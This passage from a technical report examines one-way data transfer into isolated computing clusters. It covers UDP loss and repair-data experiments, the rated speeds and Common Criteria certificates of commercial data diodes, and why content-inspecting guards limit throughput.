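Story and den Besten made transfers more reliable by moving the writing to a helper thread, so that the main thread could keep reading. At 500 Mbps, transfers succeeded in 33% of trials with a single thread and in all trials with a helper. Larger packets also helped on Linux, because the receiver had fewer of them to handle. The fastest setting that succeeded in every trial without administrator rights combined a helper thread, the largest possible UDP packets and a limit of 500 Mbps, and took 2.45 seconds. With no speed limit, the same program took 1.31 seconds and succeeded in 99.95% of trials. Both times include a fifth of a second that the receiver waited after the last packet.

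Sending more slowly did not always improve reliability. The single-threaded version succeeded in 33% of trials at 500 Mbps, 75% at 750 Mbps and more than 99% with no rate limit. A sender that reads from an uneven source might become less reliable when its input slows. Story and den Besten recommend filling the gaps with padding or repeated packets to keep the rate constant.

The 500 Mbps limit applies to someone who cannot change the operating system's settings. With superuser rights, the researchers enlarged the Linux receive buffer to 8.4 MB, and all 10,000 transfers then succeeded at a nominal 1 Gbps, taking 1.40 seconds each. A developer who owns the receiving server could make the same change. On the Mac minis, ordinary programs can request a buffer of that size, and with it standard packets at 1 Gbps succeeded every time, where they had always failed before.

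### Repair data in practice

The same experiments covered three existing programs on Linux. Netcat, a general-purpose network tool, has no protection against loss. UDPcast and lidi, a one-way transfer program from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, both offer FEC. The researchers also wrote a fuller program, pydiode, which sends each group of packets more than once.

| Program | Protection | Speed limit | Transfers that succeeded | Average time for 1 gigabit |
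|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test program | None | None | 99.95% | 1.31 s |
| Test program | None | 500 Mbps | 100% | 2.45 s |
| netcat | None | None | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast | None | None | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast | 16 repair packets per 128 | None | 99.63% | 2.99 s |
| UDPcast | 32 repair packets per 128 | 750 Mbps | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 2% repair data (default) | None | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
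| lidi | 50% repair data | None | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode | Everything sent once | None | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode | Everything sent twice | None | 100% | 2.35 s |

The formula predicts lidi's times well. On a 1 Gbps link, it gives 1.07 seconds with 2% repair data, 1.57 with 50% and 2.09 with 100%. Story and den Besten measured 1.11, 1.61 and 2.14 seconds. For UDPcast with 16 repair packets per 128, the formula gives about 1.2 seconds, but the transfer took 2.99 because the program was slower than the link.

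The 8.5 Gbps figure looks optimistic because, in these tests, UDPcast sometimes failed at every speed with 16 repair packets per 128 data packets. It needed 32 to avoid failures, which would reduce a 10 Gbps link to 7.7 Gbps. On Linux, lidi was the fastest program to succeed every time, but it needed half as much repair data as original data, far above its default.

One-way links need so much repair data because packets are lost in bursts. With 16 repair packets, the receiver can rebuild a group of 128 if it misses no more than 16 packets from the group, but a brief buffer overflow can drop more than that at once. When lidi sent 2% repair data, each block of about 500 packets had only about 10 repair packets. The transfers that failed had lost a median of 57 packets, compared with 2.5 for the few that recovered from losses. UDPcast can split each chunk of data into several groups, so that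 a burst does less damage to any one of them. By default, pydiode sends a second copy of each packet 100 packets after the first, which is farther apart than the longest burst measured in the test program's buffer overflows on the Macs, 80 packets.

Other developers also recommend generous redundancy. The documentation for cea-sec's *hairgap*, a discontinued French tool, suggests 50% redundant data in large blocks for very reliable transfers. RaptorQ is efficient when few packets are lost. *SCDP* (2019), a paper on data centre networks, estimates about a one-in-a-million chance of failing to rebuild a block when the receiver has two more packets than the block originally contained. On an ordinary network the receiver can then request another packet, but a receiver behind a diode has to discard the block.

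Repair settings are also easy to get wrong. Lidi's *Performance and fiability parameters*, the manual for a separate version of the program, gives a default of 6,000 bytes of repair data for each 60,000 bytes of original data. It also advises operators to raise the packet size from 1,500 to 9,000 bytes for speed. But that version creates no repair packets if the repair data would not fill one packet. An operator who raises the packet size to 9,000 bytes and keeps the default amount of repair data therefore gets no repair packets.

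The receiving program also affects the cluster's security, since it runs on the high side and processes whatever the low side sends. Story and den Besten counted 1,887 lines of code in pydiode and 7,709 in UDPcast. lidi has 3,592 lines and depends on another 887,355 written by others. A reviewer could read all of pydiode, but probably not all the code lidi relies on.

### From one gigabit to one petabyte

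If a developer sent a petabyte as 8 million pieces of 1 gigabit and 99.95% succeeded, about 4,000 pieces would fail. This is a rough guide, because the success rate varied between runs. In a second series with the same settings, 99.81% of trials succeeded, which would mean about 15,000 failed pieces per petabyte.

Even the settings that never failed are unproven at petabyte scale. Ten thousand trials move 1.25 TB, which is 1/800 of a petabyte. With no failures in 10,000 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level, and at that rate 2,400 pieces per petabyte would fail.

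Even a perfectly responsive receiver would not eliminate packet loss. The researchers attributed nearly all losses to buffer overflow, but about one packet in 50 million was lost for reasons they could not identify. One petabyte fills about 680 billion standard packets, so at the same rate about 14,000 would be lost. Transfers of this size therefore need FEC or repeated sending, even after careful tuning.

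With a return path, the sender could resend only the 4,000 failed pieces, which total 500 GB and would take less than seven minutes at 10 Gbps. Without one, the sender does not know which pieces failed and has to protect all 8 million. Sending the whole petabyte a second time takes more than nine days at the same speed. Staff could carry a list of failed pieces out of the cluster, and it would take up only about 16 kilobytes. But an attacker on the low side would learn from the list what had arrived, which an inbound diode is meant to prevent.

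Long transfers also depend on the stability of the computers at each end. When Story and den Besten repeatedly sent 1-terabit streams between the Mac minis, the operating systems crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours of testing, whereas sending 1 PB at 1 Gbps takes 93 days.

### Measurements at 10 Gbps and above

A test at 1 Gbps cannot show whether the same software would work at 100 Gbps. Standard packets arrive about every 12 microseconds at 1 Gbps and every 0.12 microseconds at 100 Gbps. At 1 Gbps, Linux's default buffer can hold everything that arrives while the receiving program pauses for one millisecond. At 100 Gbps, the buffer fills in 17 microseconds and the same pause loses about 8,000 packets, far more than the repair settings in the experiments could replace.

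Christensen and Richter tested UDP at 10 Gbps for the European Spallation Source, a neutron research facility in Sweden. They sent 400 GB at a time between two servers through a switch, using one processor core on each side and a 12 MB receive buffer. They lost no packets when each carried at least 2,200 bytes of data. Below that size, loss rose abruptly, from about one packet in a million at 2,000 bytes to 7% at 1,700 bytes and 20% at 1,472 bytes, the standard size.

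Their result shows that a 10 Gbps link can run close to full speed with ordinary Linux networking, provided that the whole path supports jumbo frames. It may not carry over to a diode's servers, which also have to rebuild, check and store files. The facility's detectors could also tolerate some loss, since the processing software discarded about 24% of the data from one prototype anyway. But a file in a training dataset fails its checksum if a single piece is missing.

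Lidi needs substantial tuning to transfer data at 10 Gbps. ANSSI's *Tweaking parameters* recommends a receive buffer of 97.5 MB, more than 450 times the Linux default, to avoid losses with lidi's standard settings. Story and den Besten did not use a buffer this large with lidi, so their results may understate what it can do on a server that the operator controls. The manual for the separate version gives a maximum of 3 Gbps per sending thread, so reaching 10 Gbps takes at least four threads. The manual also recommends reserving processor cores for receiving UDP packets, which it identifies as the most demanding step on the receiving side.

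Faster systems usually use kernel bypass, which lets a program collect packets directly from the network card without going through the operating system's network software. *Joyride* (2025), a paper on redesigning Linux networking, reports that one processor core using a common kernel-bypass toolkit can handle 10 Gbps with 1,500-byte packets. With larger packets, one or two cores can approach 100 Gbps. The toolkit handles only raw packets, so the diode's software would have to do everything else itself.

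Radio astronomers have long dealt with this problem because telescopes send continuous one-way streams of UDP packets to computers that cannot request lost packets again. *Real-time stream processing in radio astronomy* (2019) lists systems that used kernel bypass to receive between 24.8 and 68 Gbps per server. The *Performance tuning* guide for spead2, software that receives such streams, recommends jumbo frames at 10 Gbps and above. For receivers that cannot bypass the operating system, it also suggests removing the firewall where possible, which the owner of a high-security cluster might not want to do.

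The fastest of these tests, reported in *A 400Gbit Ethernet core enabling High Data Rate Streaming from FPGAs* (Liu, Burnett and colleagues, 2024), sent packets holding 8,192 bytes from one server to another over a 400 Gbps link. After the first moments of the test, the receiving server moved about 360 Gbps through its main memory and on to two graphics processors without losing packets. The transmitter could reach 380 Gbps, but the researchers slowed it down to match the receiver. *EJ-FAT Joint ESnet JLab FPGA Accelerated Transport Load Balancer* (2023) describes a test at 100 Gbps that streamed simulated detector data into a simulated computing cluster.

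None of these fast tests ran through a commercial diode, and Liu and colleagues did not write the data to disk. But the tests show that UDP itself does not limit one-way links to 10 Gbps. If the 32 repair packets per 128 data packets that UDPcast needed at 1 Gbps were also enough at 100 Gbps, a link with jumbo frames would deliver about 79 Gbps. That speed would require a receiver tuned as well as the astronomers' and at least three drives of the kind used in the 6G recording system.

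Owl Cyber Defense says its diodes lose no data within their specified bandwidth and never need to resend a packet. The measurements at 10 and 400 Gbps make this plausible for dedicated, carefully tuned equipment, but Story and den Besten note that commercial vendors publish no reliability data to check it against. A buyer would also need to know whether the specified bandwidth includes headers and repair data. Depending on the answer, a 10 Gbps link could deliver anywhere from 4.8 to 9.9 Gbps.

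## Rated speeds of commercial diodes and unidirectional gateways

Commercial data diodes and unidirectional gateways for industrial sites usually run at 100 Mbps to 1 Gbps. Most makers' fastest option is 10 Gbps, and a few products reach 100 Gbps. These are the makers' own figures. Evaluators have examined many of the devices for security, but nobody appears to have published an independent test of how fast any of them transfers files.

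### 100 Mbps to 1 Gbps

A plant that sends out temperatures, pressures and alarms needs little bandwidth. OPSWAT's *MetaDefender Unidirectional Security Gateway* starts at 100 Mbps, and customers can upgrade it to 1 Gbps on site. Owl Cyber Defense (2023) lists an older unit in 26, 155 and 1,000 Mbps configurations. The unit has 1 Gbps network ports, so the slowest configuration runs at less than 3% of the port speed. Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl Talon One*, a small device that clips onto the rails inside industrial cabinets, reaches 1 Gbps. Siemens also makes a one-way gateway, the Data Capture Unit, which sends equipment data to the cloud, but its description gives no speed.

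Governments use 1 Gbps devices too. *SINA One Way*, a 2018 data sheet from the German security company secunet, describes a 1 Gbps gateway that brings open material into networks classified up to SECRET. At that speed, Case A's 60 TB text corpus would take 5.6 days to load, compared with 56 days at 100 Mbps.

### 10 Gbps

Some 10 Gbps products consist of a single one-way part. Arbit (2025) sells an optical module less than 6 cm long that plugs into a standard network port. It contains a light receiver but no transmitter, and it has no firmware to attack or update. Advenica makes a 10 Gbps diode in the same format for links of up to 10 km. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes a sealed box that turns incoming light into an electrical signal and back into light. It comes in 1 and 10 Gbps versions. BAE Systems' 2018 data sheet, *Data Diode*,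 describes a similar optical repeater that runs at 100 Mbps, 1 Gbps or 10 Gbps.

The 10 Gbps rating of these parts is the speed of the optical signal. Delivered throughput depends mostly on servers and software that the rating does not cover.

Other makers include the servers with their gateways. Waterfall's *WF 600 Brochure* (2023) describes a 1 or 10 Gbps gateway with both host computers in a single chassis. OPSWAT uses larger servers for its 10 Gbps option than for its basic gateway. ST Engineering's *CyberTransporter 1280* and the larger models in its *CyberTransporter 5000 series* all have 10 Gbps one-way links, although their file-transfer ratings are much lower. In May 2026, Patton (2026) announced a cheaper alternative, a 10 Gbps kit that combines its one-way optical modules with Probity's software and runs on ordinary network equipment.

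There are fewer independent designs than brands. Nexor, a British supplier, offers 1 and 10 Gbps diodes but gets the hardware from manufacturers in the UK and the Netherlands. The Dutch hardware is probably the Fort Fox diode, which Sentyron now sells under its own name at the same two speeds. Everfox gives no speed on its product page and suggests adding diodes when a customer needs more throughput.

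A few products are rated between 10 and 100 Gbps. CyberSecTools' product directory page *Sphyrna NGXS UGW-200* describes a Canadian gateway with a 25 Gbps diode and a maximum throughput of 20 Gbps, and lists "AI enclave applications" among its uses. The directory's *Sphyrna NGXS UGW-100* page lists a 10 Gbps diode and a maximum throughput of 8 Gbps for the smaller model.

### 100 Gbps

Commercial one-way devices now reach 100 Gbps, so descriptions of the diode market that end at a few tens of gigabits per second are out of date. Owl Cyber Defense (2025) launched Talon Torrent, rated at up to 100 Gbps, in May 2025, and Garland Technology and Patton also offer one-way devices at that speed. Of these, only Torrent comes with the servers and software that a file transfer needs.

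Owl Cyber Defense's Torrent system has a sending card and a receiving card, each in its own host server, connected by a fibre. The company's *Next-Gen High Speed Data Diode Solutions* (2025) lists cards at up to 10, 50 and 100 Gbps, while its product page, *Owl Talon Torrent*, mentions only the 10 and 100 Gbps versions. The cards are protocol filtering diodes, whose hardware ends the incoming network protocol, checks the data against the permitted format and rebuilds it for the far side. An ordinary gateway does this in software, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

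Owl Cyber Defense lists AI model training among Torrent's uses, but in its example, classified research data moves out to unclassified systems for further computing. An isolated training cluster mainly needs to bring data in.

Garland Technology's *1U Hardware Data Diode* describes a box with four separate 100 Gbps paths, each connecting one input port to one output port. Engineers can use it to send copies of network traffic to a monitoring tool while blocking any return traffic. The box has no software, settings or network address, so a developer who wanted to load a dataset through it would have to supply the servers and a one-way transfer program such as lidi. The 100 Gbps optical module that Patton (2026) announced in January would require the same additions. It carries four 25 Gbps channels up to 10 km, and Patton expected to begin deliveries in April.

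Torrent would load Case A's corpus in 80 minutes at its full rated speed. Case B needs 132 Gbps, more than any single link in this class can carry.

### Product table

The table gives the makers' figures, except for the two Sphyrna gateways, whose figures come from the directory. Ratings such as EAL4+ and EAL7+ are levels in Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. The levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, and a plus sign marks requirements beyond the standard set for that level. "Not given" in the file-transfer column means that the maker publishes a headline speed but no separate one for files.

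| Product | Rated speed | Stated file-transfer speed | Technology | Certificate or approval | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl Cyber Defense Talon Torrent | 10, 50 or 100 Gbps | Up to 100 Gbps | Filtering cards in two servers, with software | US government validation, February 2026 | May 2025 |
| Garland Technology 1U diode | 4 × 100 Gbps | None; no file software | One-way ports for monitoring | None listed | Undated |
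| Patton QSFX-100DD | 100 Gbps | None; no file software | One-way optical module | None listed | January 2026 |
| Sphyrna UGW-200 (CyberSecTools) | 25 Gbps | 20 Gbps maximum throughput | Gateway | EAL4+ | Undated |
| Sphyrna UGW-100 (CyberSecTools) | 10 Gbps | 8 Gbps maximum throughput | Gateway | EAL4+ | Undated |
| ST Engineering 5000 series | 10 or 10 + 10 Gbps | 500 Mbps, 1 Gbps or 1 + 1 Gbps | Gateway | EAL4+ | 2026 |
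| ST Engineering 1280 | 10 Gbps | 200 Mbps | Gateway | Common Criteria pending | 2026 |
| Arbit Data Diode | 10 Gbps (1 Gbps optional) | Not given | Receive-only optical module | EAL7+; NATO and EU top secret | May 2025 |
| Fort Fox diode (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh) | 1 or 10 Gbps | None; hardware only | Sealed optical box | EAL7+ | August 2023 |
| Nexor Data Diode | 1 or 10 Gbps | Not given | Partners' optical hardware | EAL7+, or the UK government's CAPS scheme | Undated |
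| Waterfall WF-600 | 1 or 10 Gbps | Not given | One-way boards and two host computers | EAL4+, August 2025 to August 2030 | 2023 |
| OPSWAT gateway | 100 Mbps, 1 or 10 Gbps | Not given | Two servers with one-way link | EAL4+ | Undated |
| Patton and Probity kit | 10 Gbps | Not given | One-way modules with software | On a US National Security Agency (NSA) list | May 2026 |
| BAE Systems Data Diode | 100 Mbps, 1 or 10 Gbps | Not given | Optical repeater | EAL7+ for 100 Mbps and 1 Gbps only | 2018 |
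| secunet SINA One Way | 1 Gbps | Depends on mode and protocol | Diode and two servers | Approved for SECRET and NATO SECRET | January 2018 |
| Owl Cyber Defense Talon One | 1 Gbps | Not given | All-in-one device | EAL4+ | Undated |

### Link ratings and file-transfer ratings

ST Engineering is unusual in publishing both the speed of the one-way link and the speed at which files cross it. For the CyberTransporter 1280, it gives a "unidirectional media transfer rate" of 10 Gbps and a file-transfer throughput of 200 Mbps, one-fiftieth of the link speed. The two Sphyrna gateways also have a pair of figures, but the lower one is a maximum throughput and may not refer to files.

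| Product | Link rating | File-transfer rating or maximum throughput | Ratio | 60 TB at link rating | 60 TB at lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberTransporter 1280 | 10 Gbps | 200 Mbps | 50 | 13 hours | 28 days |
| CyberTransporter 5280 | 10 Gbps | 500 Mbps | 20 | 13 hours | 11 days |
| CyberTransporter 5282 | 10 Gbps | 1 Gbps | 10 | 13 hours | 5.6 days |
| CyberTransporter 5283 | 10 + 10 Gbps | 1 + 1 Gbps | 10 | 6.7 hours | 2.8 days |
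| Sphyrna UGW-100 | 10 Gbps | 8 Gbps | 1.25 | 13 hours | 17 hours |
| Sphyrna UGW-200 | 25 Gbps | 20 Gbps | 1.25 | 5.3 hours | 6.7 hours |

A developer who planned around the 1280's 10 Gbps figure would expect Case A's corpus to arrive overnight, but it would arrive four weeks later. The ratio of quoted speed to actual transfer speed varies so much between products that a buyer cannot estimate one from the other.

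Packet headers and repair data could explain the Sphyrna ratio. With 32 repair packets per 128 data packets, a 10 Gbps link delivers 7.7 to 7.9 Gbps, close to the 8 Gbps in the directory. They cannot explain ST Engineering's ratio, because with standard packets the sender would have to transmit everything about 48 times to reduce the 1280's link to 200 Mbps.

The servers are a more likely cause. ST Engineering gives the 5280 and the 5282 the same link speed, memory and network ports, but the 5282 has larger disks (1.8 TB each instead of 880 GB) and twice the file-transfer rating. This suggests that storage accounts for the difference, but the company does not explain it, and the processors or software settings may differ too. The network ports can also limit throughput. Buyers of any of these models choose either two 1 Gbps ports or two 10 Gbps ports for each server, and two 1 Gbps ports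 cannot fill a 10 Gbps diode.

Throughput is even lower for small files. ST Engineering promises more than 200 files a second for files under 10 KB. At 200 files of 10 KB a second, the gateway delivers 16 Mbps, 1/625 of its link rating. Sending the 245 billion raw web pages that Reflection collected for Beam as separate files at 200 a second would take almost 39 years. Packing thousands of pages into each file, as Common Crawl does with its archives, avoids most of this slowdown.

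ST Engineering's older brochure, *CyberTransporter* (2025), advertises up to 1 Gbps and more than 10 TB of files a day. A steady 1 Gbps moves 10.8 TB in 24 hours, so reaching the daily figure would require almost continuous transfer. This confirms that the 1 Gbps rating refers to files.

Several makers publish a single speed and qualify it. secunet lists 1 Gbps but notes that the actual rate depends on the operating mode and protocol. Advenica's *Technical specifications*, for the software that runs on either side of its diodes, recommends a setup with 1 Gbps network interfaces. With the 10 Gbps diode, throughput depends on the customer's hardware and on a limit the customer sets. According to Arbit's 2021 white paper, the choice between 1 and 10 Gbps depends on the licence as well as the hardware. Nexor says its diodes run "at wire speed", meaning the full speed of the network connection.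 This speed is a property of the optical part.

Owl Cyber Defense quotes 100 Gbps both for the Torrent card and for file transfer. If the cards use an ordinary 100 Gbps Ethernet link, files must transfer at less than 100 Gbps, because headers alone take 0.7% to 4.3% of the capacity, before any repair data. Tim Fahl, the company's chief technology officer, said at the launch that actual performance depends on the deployment, including how efficiently data reaches the diode.

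Storage limits how long a gateway can run at its rating. The CyberTransporter 1280's two 880 GB disks hold less than 24 minutes of data arriving at 10 Gbps, so the receiving side must pass files on continuously. Arbit recommends that the servers beside its diode have disk space for twice the daily traffic for each day of traffic the operator wants to be able to resend. A 10 Gbps link running all day carries 108 TB, so being able to resend one day's traffic would take 216 TB of disk. In Arbit's system, an operator starts a resend manually through a web page on the sending side.

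Makers publish less about losses than about speed. ST Engineering specifies no more than one lost file in 5 million. If a petabyte crossed as 8 million files of 1 gigabit each, that rate would allow one or two losses, while the best unprotected settings in Story and den Besten's experiments would have lost thousands of files. The 2025 brochure mentions a test of more than 5 million transfers with no loss, but that result is still compatible with a true loss rate of 3 in 5 million, or about five files per petabyte at that file size. The brochure does not give the size of the test files, and larger files have more packets to lose.

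Arbit's white paper gives an upper limit of 3.75 failures per 10 billion packets, if the entry it labels "MTBF" (mean time between failures) is actually a rate per packet. At that rate, about 255 of the 680 billion standard packets in a petabyte would fail. A modest amount of repair data could fix that many unless the failures came in bursts.

To compare a product with the requirements of Cases A to C, a buyer should ask for the throughput it delivers with files of the intended size, sustained for at least a day with the maker's recommended repair settings. Of the products in the table, only ST Engineering's come with a file rate, a small-file rate and a loss limit together, but the company does not describe the test conditions.

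### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

For a Common Criteria evaluation, the maker writes a security target, which defines the part of the product to be evaluated and the properties it must have. A laboratory examines that part, and a national authority issues the certificate. The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) indicates how rigorous the examination was. At EAL4, evaluators check that the maker designed, tested and reviewed the product methodically. EAL7, the highest level, adds a mathematical model of the security policy, a formal description of the top-level design and complete independent testing.

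The assurance level does not measure speed. The van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh security target contains two functional requirements, both about the direction in which information may flow, so a diode that lost half of its packets could satisfy them.

The gap between EAL4+ and EAL7+ is narrower for diodes than it appears from the numbers. The EAL4+ targets for Waterfall's and OPSWAT's products both add AVA_VAN.5, the scheme's most demanding vulnerability analysis, which the Fort Fox target also includes. The remaining difference is mostly in formal proof and in how thorough the testing and documentation are. Arbit described its diode as one of only two IT products in the world then listed at EAL7+, the top level.

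Formal proof is practical for Fort Fox because the box is so simple, with no software, firmware, programmable logic or memory. Its EAL7+ evaluation covers the whole of the one-way part but nothing else on the transfer path. *OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode Security Target* (Fernández Otero, 2024) describes an EAL4+ evaluation that covers more of the path in less depth. It includes the modified optical modules and the two programs that send and receive data across them, but excludes the web interface, the settings database and the software that handles industrial protocols.

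Waterfall's (2024) security target covers only two circuit boards, one that sends and one that receives. It excludes the host computers and the software that organises, encodes and filters the data. Waterfall sells versions of the WF-600 with different processors but identical evaluated boards. Evaluators therefore did not have to examine the parts most likely to determine file-transfer speed. A developer could use faster host computers to raise throughput without changing the evaluated hardware.

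Certificates also depend on assumptions about the installation. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh assume the Fort Fox units are the only connection between the two networks and all point the same way. Several diodes in parallel meet this condition, but a cluster with one diode for inbound data and another for outbound telemetry does not. Fernández Otero assumes the OPSWAT diode is the only channel between the networks. An AI developer that needs traffic in both directions would still benefit from the one-way hardware but could not cite either certificate as evidence that the whole boundary is secure.

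The Fort Fox target also requires a power supply that nobody on the receiving network can control. Otherwise, someone there could signal to the sending network by switching the diode off and on, because the sending equipment would detect whether the link was up. This rules out letting an isolated cluster's own power-management software control the diode.

### Certificates at the highest speeds

Speed alone does not prevent certification. The two Fort Fox versions differ only in speed, and one security target covers both. Arbit (2024) likewise claims EAL7+ for its 1 and 10 Gbps versions. However, the sec-certs archive lists the 10 Gbps certificate as valid from 7 April 2021 to 7 April 2026, so a buyer now needs to confirm that Arbit has renewed it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Waterfall Unidirectional Security Gateway WF-600 Version F* (2025) lists an August 2030 expiry date for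 the WF-600 certificate.

BAE Systems' 2018 data sheet lists 100 Mbps, 1 Gbps and 10 Gbps versions, but it limits both the EAL7+ certificate and a US government listing for cross-domain products to the two slower ones. A reader could easily assume that the 10 Gbps version is EAL7+ certified too.

It is unclear whether OPSWAT's EAL4+ certification covers its fastest models. Fernández Otero lists 1, 10 and 25 Gbps optical modules for the NetWall diode, but the evaluated appliances are a pair of half-depth rack units and a pair of small rail-mounted ones. OPSWAT delivers the 10 Gbps version of its separate gateway product on enterprise servers, and claims EAL4+ on the product's page without distinguishing between speeds. ST Engineering's EAL4+ certification covers the 5000 series, including the model with two 10 Gbps links, but the certificate for the newer 1280 is pending.

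None of the three makers of 100 Gbps products cites a Common Criteria certificate for those products. Patton's 10 Gbps modules are on an NSA list, but in announcing its 100 Gbps module, the company mentions only support for guidance from the Department of Homeland Security. Owl Cyber Defense's certificate is for the diode inside the 1 Gbps Talon One.

Owl Cyber Defense's *U.S. Government Verifies Owl Talon Torrent as Approved Protocol Filtering Diode* (2026) reports that Torrent passed a US government evaluation for protocol filtering diodes. The evaluation may matter more than a Common Criteria level to an American developer working with the security agencies, because it covers filtering as well as one-way flow. The announcement lists several speeds up to 100 Gbps, but it does not specify which cards the government tested or give any measured throughput.

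## How guards inspect data, and why inspection limits speed

Unlike a diode, a guard has to read each item and decide whether to release it, and the time this takes depends on what the item contains. The fastest guards have stated speeds of about 10 Gbps, mostly for streams and for messages in known formats. Arbitrary files usually take longer.

### One item through a guard

Suppose a developer sends a guard one web page for a text corpus, formatted as a JSON record. JSON is a text format in which each value has a name and can contain other values. This record has fields for the page's address, the date and the text.

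1. The guard receives the record through a network adaptor on the low side.
2. The adaptor ends the protocol. It completes the sender's connection itself and discards the packet headers, keeping only the content.
3. A parser reads the characters and works out where each field starts and stops. A record with a missing bracket fails here.
4. The guard compares the result with a schema, a list of the permitted fields and their types and lengths. A record with an unexpected fourth field fails here.
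5. Filters examine the content, for example by scanning for viruses. Some guards also rebuild files, extracting the information from the original and writing it into a new file.
6. The guard logs its decision.
7. An adaptor on the high side opens a new connection and releases the record.

In Data Guard, a product that Everfox now sells, an inbound adaptor feeds a filtering process, which feeds an outbound adaptor (Forcepoint, 2024). The filtering process accepts plug-ins for virus scanning, XML (a structured text format) and file rebuilding. Everfox's *High Speed Guard* (2025) describes a product that can return failed files to a queue on the source system or redirect them to a different guard, instead of deleting them.

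Most of these checks concern form, so a poisoned training example stored as a valid record would pass all seven steps.

Accredited guards often check everything more than once. Everfox's High Speed Guard has two separate filtering engines, and Boeing's *HardwareWall 2U-3L-5 Tactical Secure Data Transfer System* (2025) lists redundant, independent filters that data cannot bypass. This protects against a flaw in any one filter but takes more computing. Two filters that can each read 10 Gbps have a combined throughput of 5 Gbps if they take turns on one processor, but they can maintain 10 Gbps if each has its own processor and they work on successive items at the same time.

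### Why file size and format matter

Each item costs a guard some fixed work, such as opening a connection and writing a log entry, plus work that grows with its size:

time per item = fixed work + size ÷ reading speed

The table assumes 1 millisecond of fixed work and filters that read at 10 Gbps. Both numbers are illustrative.

| Item size | Fixed work | Reading time | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
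| 10 KB | 1 ms | 0.008 ms | 79 Mbps |
| 1 MB | 1 ms | 0.8 ms | 4.4 Gbps |
| 100 MB | 1 ms | 80 ms | 9.9 Gbps |

A guard with enough processor cores can handle many small items at once, which recovers much of the lost speed. Packing thousands of web pages into one large file also helps, but the parser still has to check every page, and one bad page can cause the guard to reject the whole file. The guard must also hold each file until the last check has passed, because it cannot recall data it has already released.

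When data arrives compressed, a guard has to inspect more content than the link carries. Common Crawl's August 2026 page captures are more than four times as large once unpacked, so a guard receiving them at 10 Gbps would have to inspect about 43 Gbps of content.

Video is even harder to inspect. Forcepoint's Data Guard decodes video frames for inspection and then re-encodes them. Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solutions For Military and Intelligence Operations* (2025) lists the company's full-motion video guard with a bandwidth of up to 10 Gbps but a capacity of 18 high-definition streams. At 10 Mbps per stream, that is only 180 Mbps. If the guard handled video only at playback speed, one unit would take about 85 years to process the 13.5 million hours in the LAION-BVD dataset. Re-encoding also discards some picture detail, which matters to a developer who wants to train on the original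 files.

Guards can skip most of this work for short messages in a fixed format. Military message formats specify which fields appear and what each may contain, so the guard can check a message in memory against a small set of rules, without unpacking an archive or decoding a picture.

Two Everfox guards transfer streams faster than files. High Speed Guard sustains over 9 Gbps with a file-streaming protocol that a US intelligence agency helped design for speed. Its "drop box" feature, which copies whatever appears on ordinary file servers, moves 1.8 to 3 TB an hour, or 4 to 6.7 Gbps. For Data Guard, NATO's *Everfox Data Guard* lists 8.5 Gbps over TCP, 6 Gbps over HTTPS and 5 Gbps over UDP, but only "200Gb/hr" for files. That is 0.06 Gbps if the unit is gigabits and 0.44 Gbps if NATO meant gigabytes. Case A's 60 TB text corpus would take 16 hours at the TCP speed. At the file speed, it would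 take 100 days if the unit is gigabits and 12.5 days if it is gigabytes.

Inspection may not explain the whole gap, since copying files also involves disks and often encryption. Neither listing gives the rules the guards applied during the speed tests, and a guard with simple rules will run faster than one with strict rules.

### Software filters and programmable chips

A software filter runs on a general-purpose processor, where the operating system handles every packet before the filter receives it. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, can run many checks in parallel as data flows through. Everfox's *High Speed Verifier* (2025) describes a device that inspects data in hardware logic at line speed, with a separate verifier for each direction. Everfox's main security argument is that nobody has to trust any software to be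 sure the verification takes place.

FPGAs are fast at simple, fixed tasks. According to nacicankaya, FPGAs used in automated stock trading can parse network protocols and timestamp traffic at 800 Gbps and above, and mid-range FPGAs can compute modern hashes (digital fingerprints of data) at the same speeds. Packet headers suit FPGAs because their fields are in predictable places.

Checking nested content is much slower. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* (Cliche, Brock and colleagues, 2026 conference paper) reports tests on a chip that combines ordinary processor cores with an FPGA. Two virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers) represented two security domains. JSON messages of 1 to 1,472 bytes travelled between them by three routes: a software switch, a 1 Gbps Ethernet link through the FPGA, and a new link that used memory inside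 the FPGA. On the new link, one circuit checked which machine could use each block of memory, and another could validate the JSON.

The software switch and the Ethernet link performed almost identically. The new link had up to 7 times the bandwidth for short messages and up to 4 times for longer ones. However, validation was switched off on both links in the comparison that produced the sevenfold figure. The gain came from bypassing the operating system's network software, which slows short messages most. The sevenfold figure is evidence that an FPGA can move small messages efficiently, but it does not compare hardware inspection with software inspection.

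With validation on, the new link lost up to 28% of its bandwidth and reached about 10 Mbps. That is enough for the tactical messages and video calls the researchers had in mind, but sending Case A's corpus would take about 18 months. The FPGA ran at 100 MHz, so 10 Mbps is one byte every 80 clock cycles. The parser has to track every open bracket to know where it is in the structure, and the researchers generated it automatically from a formal grammar instead of tuning it for speed. Cliche and colleagues put the parser's own limit at 24 Mbps, so reading 10 Gbps would require more than 400 copies working on separate records. The experiment used one in each direction.

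Cliche and colleagues also argue that the 10 Gbps advertised for one BAE Systems one-way product is a laboratory maximum that probably excludes content filtering. They found that other vendors offer deeper inspection but do not advertise its throughput. They cite an experimental hardware filter that reached 3 Gbps, but it examined the contents of only those packets whose headers had failed a check.

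### Raise the Bar and the approval of each site

The US government approves guards through the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office (NCDSMO), part of the National Security Agency. Its Raise the Bar security requirements cover how manufacturers design guards and how agencies install and use them. According to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, they apply to all cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information or that companies sell for export. The office updates the requirements every year, according to *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Defense Department briefing (Adam 2024).

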